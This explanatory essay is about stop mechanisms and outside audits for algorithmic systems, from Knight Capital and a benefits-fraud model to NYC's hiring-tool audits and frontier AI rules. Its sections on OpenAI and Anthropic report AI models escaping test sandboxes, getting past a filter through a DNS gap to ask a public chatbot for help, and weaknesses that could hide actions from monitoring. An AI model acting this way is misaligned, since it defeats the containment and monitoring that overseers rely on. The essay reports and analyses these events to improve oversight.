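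Cancelling orders would not have been enough to save Knight. The faulty server's orders kept becoming completed trades, which a kill switch cannot reverse, and the server would have kept sending new ones. The American rule handles this better because its limits are supposed to block orders automatically before they reach the market. The European rule is more useful for a fault that nobody foresaw when setting the limits. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a clarification from the EU's markets regulator, describes the switch as essential to risk management, but a firm still has to decide when to use it.

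### A weekly trigger for the benefits model

Suppose the data team has rebuilt the benefits model, the validator has confirmed that 60% of the model's flags are correct, and management again lets a flag suspend payment. Each week the validator draws 50 flags at random, and experienced caseworkers decide the flagged cases afresh. If 20 or fewer of the flags are correct, the agency halts the model.

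If the model's true accuracy is *p*, the chance of a halt in any one week is the sum of C(50, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ for every *k* from 0 to 20. For a model that is 60% accurate, the chance is 0.34%, so the agency would halt a sound model about once every six years. For a model that is 40% accurate, the chance is 56%, and the halt comes after 1.8 weeks on average. The table compares this trigger with a stricter and a more lenient one.

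| Halt if the number correct is | Average wait at 60% | Average wait at 48% | Average wait at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 or fewer | About 100 years | 31 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 20 or fewer | 6 years | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 24 or fewer | 17 weeks | 2 weeks | 1 week |

At 40% accuracy, the model wrongly suspends 4,800 people a year, or about 13 a day. If the agency reviewed the model only every quarter, a fault would have existed for an average of 45 days before the review began, and the report and decision might take another ten. Over those 55 days, the model would wrongly suspend about 720 people. With the weekly check, the average is about 165, provided the fault starts at the beginning of a week and caseworkers finish the check by the end of it.

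These totals make the trigger look somewhat better than it is, because they include errors that management has accepted. Even at the approved accuracy of 60%, the model wrongly suspends about nine people a day. The fault itself accounts for about 240 of the 720 wrongful suspensions and 55 of the 165.

The trigger is also much less useful against a moderate decline. When only 48% of its flags are correct, the model wrongly suspends about 11 people a day. The weekly check would let about 500 suspensions through before it halted the model, compared with about 630 under quarterly review. The agency can do better by also totaling the results every four weeks and halting the model if 100 or fewer of the 200 flags are correct. This second check would halt a 48% model at the first total about three times out of four, and would wrongly halt a 60% model only about once in thirty years.

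No accuracy check would have been quick enough in March, when the faulty income file produced 3,000 extra flags in 19 days. The model normally raises about 22 flags a day but must have averaged about 180 in those weeks. An automatic limit of 60 a day, the kind of limit Knight lacked, would have halted it on the first day, before anyone knew what was wrong.

### False alarms and dependence

The weekly check takes 37.5 hours of caseworkers' time, somewhat more than one full-time job over a year. If a false alarm leads the agency to halt a sound model for two weeks while it investigates, the agency pays about 180 bad claims that the model would have stopped, although about 120 people with good claims also keep money they would have lost. One false alarm in six years seems acceptable. A trigger of 24 or fewer would produce about three a year, and managers would soon look for reasons to ignore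 them.

The agency can reduce the harm from false alarms by restricting the model before halting it. If 24 or fewer flags are correct, a caseworker has to confirm every flag before payment stops, which takes about 115 hours a week. If 20 or fewer are correct, the agency turns the model off. The agency can accept an early restriction even if it is often unnecessary, because nobody loses a payment through it and the model keeps finding claims worth reading.

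Dependence on the system is harder to deal with because it grows over time. In the model's first year, the agency still has caseworkers who remember how to pick out suspicious claims by hand. Five years later, some of them have left, the budget depends on the savings, and the checklist of simple rules refers to benefits that no longer exist. Halting the model has become more disruptive, although the model is no better. The agency can slow this down by working without the model for a day each quarter, which would also test the switch.

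The official with the power to halt a system will feel pressure to wait because customers depend on it. SMARS handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so disconnecting it would have let down many customers. The SEC doesn't say whether this made Knight's staff hesitate, but it would have been an understandable reason to do so.

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires builders to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output, and to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

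Owners have to decide what a safe state is. If the benefits model stops halfway through the night's claims and the remaining claimants go unpaid while they wait for a result, the halt leaves them worse off. A safe halt in this case keeps payments running. For software that controls a hospital pump, the safe state might be a fixed dose.

Article 26 also requires the owner to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the owner has reason to believe that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The Act therefore covers the means of stopping a system and the person who oversees it, but it sets no specific trigger, no maximum time for stopping, and no general rule about who approves a restart. OMB's memo M-25-21 leaves similar gaps for US federal agencies, although it requires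 them to plan for suspension.

For a benefits agency, Articles 14 and 26 take effect on 2 December 2027, the same postponed date as the Act's logging rules. The Act also exempts research and testing before a product is released, so it would not have applied to the training runs that OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026. The companies decided when to stop under their own rules.

### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

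OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, a month after it discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was moving resources to safety. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, which it says it started on 28 August.

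Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the improvements OpenAI made after the attack were not enough. On 20 September, a research model in training was trying to answer a hard question without internet access. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* says that the model tried to contact a public chatbot, but a filter blocked the request. The model then got through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. It tested the connection with a simple question about France and sent the chatbot 18 more requests for help.

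OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI said the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", in a statement quoted by NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The staff apparently had no clear rule for when to stop the run by hand.

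The wider pause that followed had a better basis, because OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the run was safe, had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. After discovering the error, the company stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out more red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to break its own defences. It decided not to resume the affected model's training and planned a fresh run instead.

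OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's evidence that teams of AI agents had tried to break out of their test environments, and that some had escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they used. It also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their actions from its monitoring. That is a fairly low standard for capable agents, which may well exploit a harder route.

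OpenAI set the conditions, ran the tests and decided that it had passed. The day before OpenAI disclosed the restart, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that the groups had not verified the fixes. A validator at the benefits agency would have wanted to repeat the tests before agreeing to a restart.

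In November, OpenAI introduced a better switch, which its *Control Room* describes as a central system that can stop any research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to do so. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each job gets an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue before producing more output. If someone has stopped the job, the software produces no more output for it. The switch doesn't depend on the job's own code, and if Control Room fails, every job loses access to the models.

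This puts the switch outside the system's control and cuts the time to halt from two and a half hours to 35 seconds. At Knight's rate of loss, a 35-second delay would still have cost about $6 million. The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, and in September the staff were unsure whether to give it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published no independent test results, and no figures on how often it has used the system or stopped a job by mistake.

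Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The next day, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the company wrote that it had postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria.

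The refusal is a good sign, since the company acted on its own tests and delayed a product it wanted to sell. To judge whether OpenAI held to its criteria, an outsider would need the results of the same tests for both models. Refusing a release also doesn't determine how the company uses the model internally. According to Exame's summary of an Axios interview, Anthropic said that keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate the risks.

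### Anthropic's pauses and its changed pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

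There is a serious argument for the change. If the most careful developer stops and the others don't, less careful companies may build the most capable systems, and the pause may make nobody safer. But a pledge that depends on a lead lapses when the race is close, which is also when developers are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic also has to judge the size of its own lead. A similar rule at the benefits agency would let the payments division cancel a halt whenever another agency was processing claims faster.

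After its models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests, the company nevertheless stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its post of 31 August. Like OpenAI, it decided for itself when to stop and when to resume.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of safety for its next models than it had reached so far. Smaller research projects are continuing and will recover part of the lost time. Anthropic is moving more than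 a hundred additional staff into safety, security and related work, and says it will extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory in January.

A company that stops before anything has gone wrong doesn't have to diagnose a fault while the system is running. But without an incident, outsiders have no particular fault whose repair they can check, and "satisfied with progress" could mean almost anything. Anthropic has at least reported fixing more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems, but that count doesn't show how many serious ones remain.

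Amodei also introduced a 14-day waiting period before Anthropic uses a new model to help build its successors. He had recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and to investors who want new models quickly. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, and by the end of the month its shares had traded below their initial price. If even the chief executive gets less than a quarter of the time he recommended, a validator several levels below him would have trouble getting more.

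Companies could ease this pressure by slowing down together, but TechSpot reports that Sam Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow development has helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit. Amodei wants federal law to require safety measures of every company, and he would let a regulator block the release of a model that is too dangerous.

Until such a law exists, Anthropic can make its January decision easier to trust while keeping the final say. In October it agreed to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices. Anthropic could give METR the criteria for resuming before the tests begin, and let METR publish whether the company met them.

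## Audits by outside firms and what the law requires

A published verdict from METR would help people outside Anthropic because they can't see how free the company's own reviewers are to disagree with management. Similarly, the benefits agency's validator and internal auditor can tell the agency head whether to trust the 60% figure, but they are much less useful to a court or a claimants' charity that suspects the agency head. An outside auditor is also worth paying for when nobody inside has the skill to test the system, or when everyone senior enough to supervise the review has already praised the model in public.

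As the Gujarat experiment showed, an outside auditor is not very independent if the audited party chooses and pays them. The agency's board or the national audit office, rather than the head of payments, could choose the auditor. If the agency has to pay, it can at least fix the fee in advance and sign a four-year contract that it can't cancel over a bad finding.

The contract should also let the auditor draw her own samples, and it should specify who may publish the report. Suppose ten agencies commission audits and five get bad results. If all five agencies with good results publish, but only one of the others does, the public sees one bad report in six, although half of the ten audits had bad results. An agency should therefore commit to publishing the report before anyone knows what the result will be.

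### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024). The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job candidates, or employees up for promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

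The audit measures how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group to get an impact ratio. In the department's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.979. US employment regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

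Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it gives the city no power to stop an employer from using an audited tool that is biased. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied and can keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. An employer that uses a tool without an audit faces a penalty of up to $500 for the first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

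The auditor can't have helped to build, sell or use the tool. During the audit, it also can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a material financial interest in either. But the rules largely leave the auditor to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out. Most employers lease their tools, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data or the tool's inner workings. Without that access, an auditor can do little more than run calculations on numbers that someone else supplies.

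### How employers decided that the law did not apply

In autumn 2023, a few months after the city began enforcing the law, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits the way a keen job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students covered 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 (5%) had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

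These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law, because some may have used no such tool and others may have used one that the law didn't cover. Nobody outside an employer could tell which was true, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

The city's rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. If two employers score applications with the same program, one that weights the score at 40% and each of two interviews at 30% needs an audit, while one that weights all three equally does not. A low score could lead both companies to reject the same candidate, who would never see the weights.

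Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), published by NYSSCPA, the state's society of accountants, quotes the co-founder of an audit firm on the usual argument, that the tool "doesn't entirely replace human decision-making". A tool doesn't have to do that to be covered by the rule, but an employer that makes this mistake is unlikely to be told.

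Discretion probably also affected which results the public saw. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. A lawyer might well advise this, since the maximum penalty for not posting is about $547,500 a year and a discrimination case can cost much more.

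The city could have narrowed this discretion without auditing every employer. It could have covered any tool that scores candidates, however much weight the employer gives the score. Or it could have required employers to publish their reasons for claiming an exemption, as OMB's memo M-25-21 requires federal agencies to do.

### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints, but when the auditors phoned the city hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told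 to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post for a firm that sells the audits the law requires.

The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and the methods. Nobody has established that all 17 broke the law, and several could belong to one company. Even so, the gap suggests that the department's reviewers either didn't know what to look for or didn't look hard. They had not consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped.

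The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. A low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because rejected applicants often don't know that a tool was involved. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to research why complaints were so rare, create a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

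### What the published audits could show

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier study's nine ratios in 386, because it counts audits, and one audit contains many ratios.

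Some of these audits contained almost no information about the tool. The city lets auditors use artificial test data when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. In another case, the test data gave every group an identical selection rate. Audits based on real applicants often pooled data from several employers, so a reader couldn't tell how the tool had performed at the company that posted the report.

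Missing data caused more trouble, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of possible results. If a tool selected *s* of the *a* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*).

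The city's own example, which includes 250 applicants of unknown sex or race, shows how wide the range can be. The tool selected 52 of 119 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.85. If all 250 unknown applicants belonged to the smaller group, the ratio would be 0.27 if the tool rejected them all and 1.58 if it selected them all. For women, a much larger group, the range is only 0.81 to 1.17.

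If the missing applicants all belonged to one group, which the researchers accept is unlikely, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. If they were spread across the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, 28% could be. An auditor could reduce the uncertainty by getting better data from the employer, but no rule requires the employer to have it.

### Four levels of assurance for frontier AI

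A hiring audit checks one statistic. The developers of the most capable AI systems make much broader claims, for example that a model won't help a terrorist or that thieves can't steal it, and most of the evidence is confidential. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much the auditors could verify.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
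|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly how a particular system behaves, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best of current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | How the company as a whole manages its risks, with more non-public evidence and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | The same across the full range of systems, processes and risks, with fewer claims taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
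| AAL-4 | All of this, and that the company has not deceived the auditor about anything that matters | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company claims that its filter blocks 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. At AAL-1, an auditor might send the filter thousands of such requests and confirm the figure, but she would largely have to rely on the company's assurance that customers get the same version. At AAL-2, she might also interview the staff who maintain the filter, read the records of decisions to loosen it, and ask whether employees use the model without it. To reach AAL-4, she would have to rule out the possibility that the company was hiding an unfiltered copy. She would probably have to account for everything that ran on the company's computers, which nobody can yet do reliably.

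Most readers will see only the word "audited", so the assurance level should appear next to the conclusion. Investigations won't always fit one level. For example, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack read internal records that an AAL-1 auditor might never see, but they couldn't query the main model.

### Who pays, when findings expire, and who checks the auditors

Frontier developers generally choose and pay their own assessors. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose all financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The Gujarat experiment is a good reason to start with a central pool and random assignment. Random assignment would be harder in AI, because a firm that is good at testing for cyberattacks may know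 nothing about biology, but whoever runs the pool could still assign a suitable team.

Audits of AI also go out of date quickly. Under Local Law 144, an audit lasts a year, even if the vendor updates the tool the next day. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors attach to each finding the conditions under which it holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when any of them fails. An audit of the benefits model might find that 60% of flags are correct for version 3.2, with a threshold of 0.70 and monthly incomes from the tax office. That finding would have lapsed on the day the tax office sent yearly incomes. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters, such as governance, in depth, conduct new reviews after a major release or incident, and automatically monitor whatever changes daily.

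The proposal also includes an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the US. The government would give final approval to its standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The 17 potential violations in New York City, which had no such body, suggest one might be useful. But the city department that was supposed to check found only one problem, so an oversight body would need the staff to repeat a random share of audits, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

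None of this gives the auditor the power to halt an AI system. Brundage and colleagues instead want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems and to make frontier companies carry explicit insurance for AI risks. If an auditor then withdrew a finding, a hospital could stop using the product or an insurer could refuse to renew. That would put real pressure on a company over the products it sells, but much less over a model it uses only internally.

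### The rules compared

| Rule | Who is audited | By whom | With what access | Who can halt the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | An outside auditor whom the developer retains | All materials reasonably necessary | Nobody under the audit provisions |
| California SB 813 | Developers that volunteer | Independent verification organisations | Depends on the developer's willingness to take part | Nobody, if the developer declines to take part |
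| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody has to be | – | – | Nobody on the strength of an audit |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Builders of high-risk systems | The builder itself for most uses; an approved outside body for some | Documents and data, and the model itself as a last resort | The outside body can withdraw its certificate; authorities can order a withdrawal |
| EU code of practice | Signatories' riskiest general-purpose models | Independent external evaluators, with exceptions | Enough access, time and resources for the evaluation | The European Commission, but not the evaluator |
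| White House accord | The companies that signed | An external auditor | No enforceable right | Only the company |

Illinois has gone furthest among the American states. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The developer can still choose the auditor and hire a different one the next year, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

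The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, but the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The report must cover whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations, and the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real power. That power is close to the "influence" that the Federal Reserve wanted validators to have in 2011.

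The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, and send the redacted copy to the state. The auditor has no separate right to publish under these provisions. An auditor who thought a redaction hid a serious problem rather than a trade secret would have to rely on an official to ask about it.

The audit is also limited to compliance with the part of the law on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they manage catastrophic risk (DLA Piper, 2026). Because developers write their own frameworks, a company that promises little and does it could get a better report than one that promises a lot and falls slightly short. The law does require the framework to address ten subjects, including risks from using a model internally.

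According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue. The law firm also says that neither New York's RAISE Act nor California's 2025 frontier AI law requires independent audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the audit requirement the most significant difference between Illinois's law and the other two.

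California has since chosen a voluntary approach. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that the bill became law on 9 September. A California State Senate press release describes a flexible framework under the Government Operations Agency, due to take effect on 1 January. Independent verification organisations will assess AI systems and models, and will have to show suitable expertise.

A voluntary audit needs a reward, or only companies that expect a good result will ask for one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) analyses an early version of SB 813 that offered a very large reward, civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. This would have attracted developers, but it would also have given them a strong reason to seek the most lenient certifier, and left the victims of a mistaken certificate with nobody to sue. In another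 version, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a state commission would have set standards and procedures for suspending an auditor's registration.

Ramos reports in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that Governor Newsom signed two audit bills on the same day. The 2025 version of AB 1405, a California audit bill, proposed that auditors enrol with the state and that the public be able to report their misconduct. Such a register could bar dishonest auditors, but it wouldn't require developers to hire an auditor.

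### Outside assessment in the EU

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market, but in most cases the builder does the assessment. Under Article 43, builders of systems for benefits, hiring and most other listed uses follow a procedure based on internal control, with no outside assessor. If the benefits agency were in the EU, it could use its model to suspend payments with only the builder's own declaration that the model met the rules.

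Outside assessors, called notified bodies, assess some biometric systems and many products that already needed outside approval, such as medical devices. The builder of a biometric system can avoid this assessment by fully applying the official technical standards, once these exist. A notified body can examine the training and test data. It can examine the trained model only if it needs to and has exhausted other reasonable ways to check.

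Notified bodies have more power over a system than any other auditor compared here. If a system stops meeting the requirements, the body must restrict, suspend or withdraw its certificate unless the builder fixes the problem in time, and the builder can't lawfully sell the system without a certificate. A substantial change to the system also requires a new assessment, which is close to the expiring audits that Brundage and colleagues want. But the builder chooses which notified body to use, so it may still be tempted to shop for a lenient one.

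General-purpose models have separate rules. Companies can sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but a company could also benefit from the scarcity. The evaluators can't stop a release. The Act lets the European Commission order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and an evaluator's report could give it grounds to do so.

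### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on what the administration calls super intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are sensible parts of a review system, and most are similar to what banks have. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so an auditor who finds a breach can report it but has no authority to turn to for enforcement.

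Earlier that month, Anthropic and OpenAI had made a more specific promise to use embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside the company. Dario Amodei made the commitment for Anthropic in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic followed up with its October agreement with METR, and OpenAI had already piloted outside review with METR and Redwood Research.

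An evaluator who is on site every week can see things a yearly auditor would miss, such as an unreleased model that staff have started using for their own work. But she can also become too friendly with the people she is watching, and the London Whale case showed that even on-site regulators can miss a great deal.

The value of the promise will depend on its terms, including whether the evaluators can choose what to examine, whether they can publish without the company's consent, and how easily the company can remove them. The company should also have to respond in writing when an evaluator recommends a halt. It would keep the final decision, but managers would find it harder to claim later that nobody had warned them.

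### Objections to outside audits

Critics of mandatory audits point out that there are too few competent auditors. Gerchick and colleagues found that only 11 firms produced the New York reports, and three of them produced more than half, although the audits required little more than division. Auditing frontier AI requires much rarer skills, and most people who have them work or have worked for the developers. Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors can form consortia or subcontract specialists, and that an accreditation programme would help the field grow. The waiting periods they propose would worsen the shortage at first, because people who had recently left a developer such as OpenAI would be unusually well qualified to audit it but not allowed to. Illinois has given itself until 2028, which leaves some time to train auditors, but not much.

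Bad audits can also do harm by reassuring people. In New York, one vendor claimed that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening, though the public version did not seem to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published case in which it had failed a tool. Gerchick and colleagues want better audits rather than none, and recommend a central public archive, a standard format and a version number for each tool. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope, level of assurance and reasoning. These measures would help a careful reader, such as an insurer, but a job applicant or benefit claimant would probably still see that a tool had passed and assume that somebody had checked everything.

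Developers worry more about leaks. An auditor with deep access could lose a company's trade secrets or expose a weakness that helps an attacker steal a model. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. They suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on site. That seems workable, but restrictions also make an audit harder to check. If an Illinois developer forbids copying and note-taking, the auditor can't easily recheck her own work, and an oversight body reviewing her would have no copies or notes to inspect.

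Cost is the most serious objection for smaller firms, because much of the work is the same whatever the client's size. A $200,000 audit takes 0.04% of a company's yearly revenue if that revenue is $500 million, but 10% if it is $2 million. Illinois deals with this by exempting smaller developers, on the reasonable assumption that few of them can afford to train the most dangerous models. New York City lets employers that use the same tool share an audit, which lowers the cost for each. But if a small firm's 60 applicants are pooled with another company's 60,000, the firm learns almost nothing about how the tool treats its own applicants.
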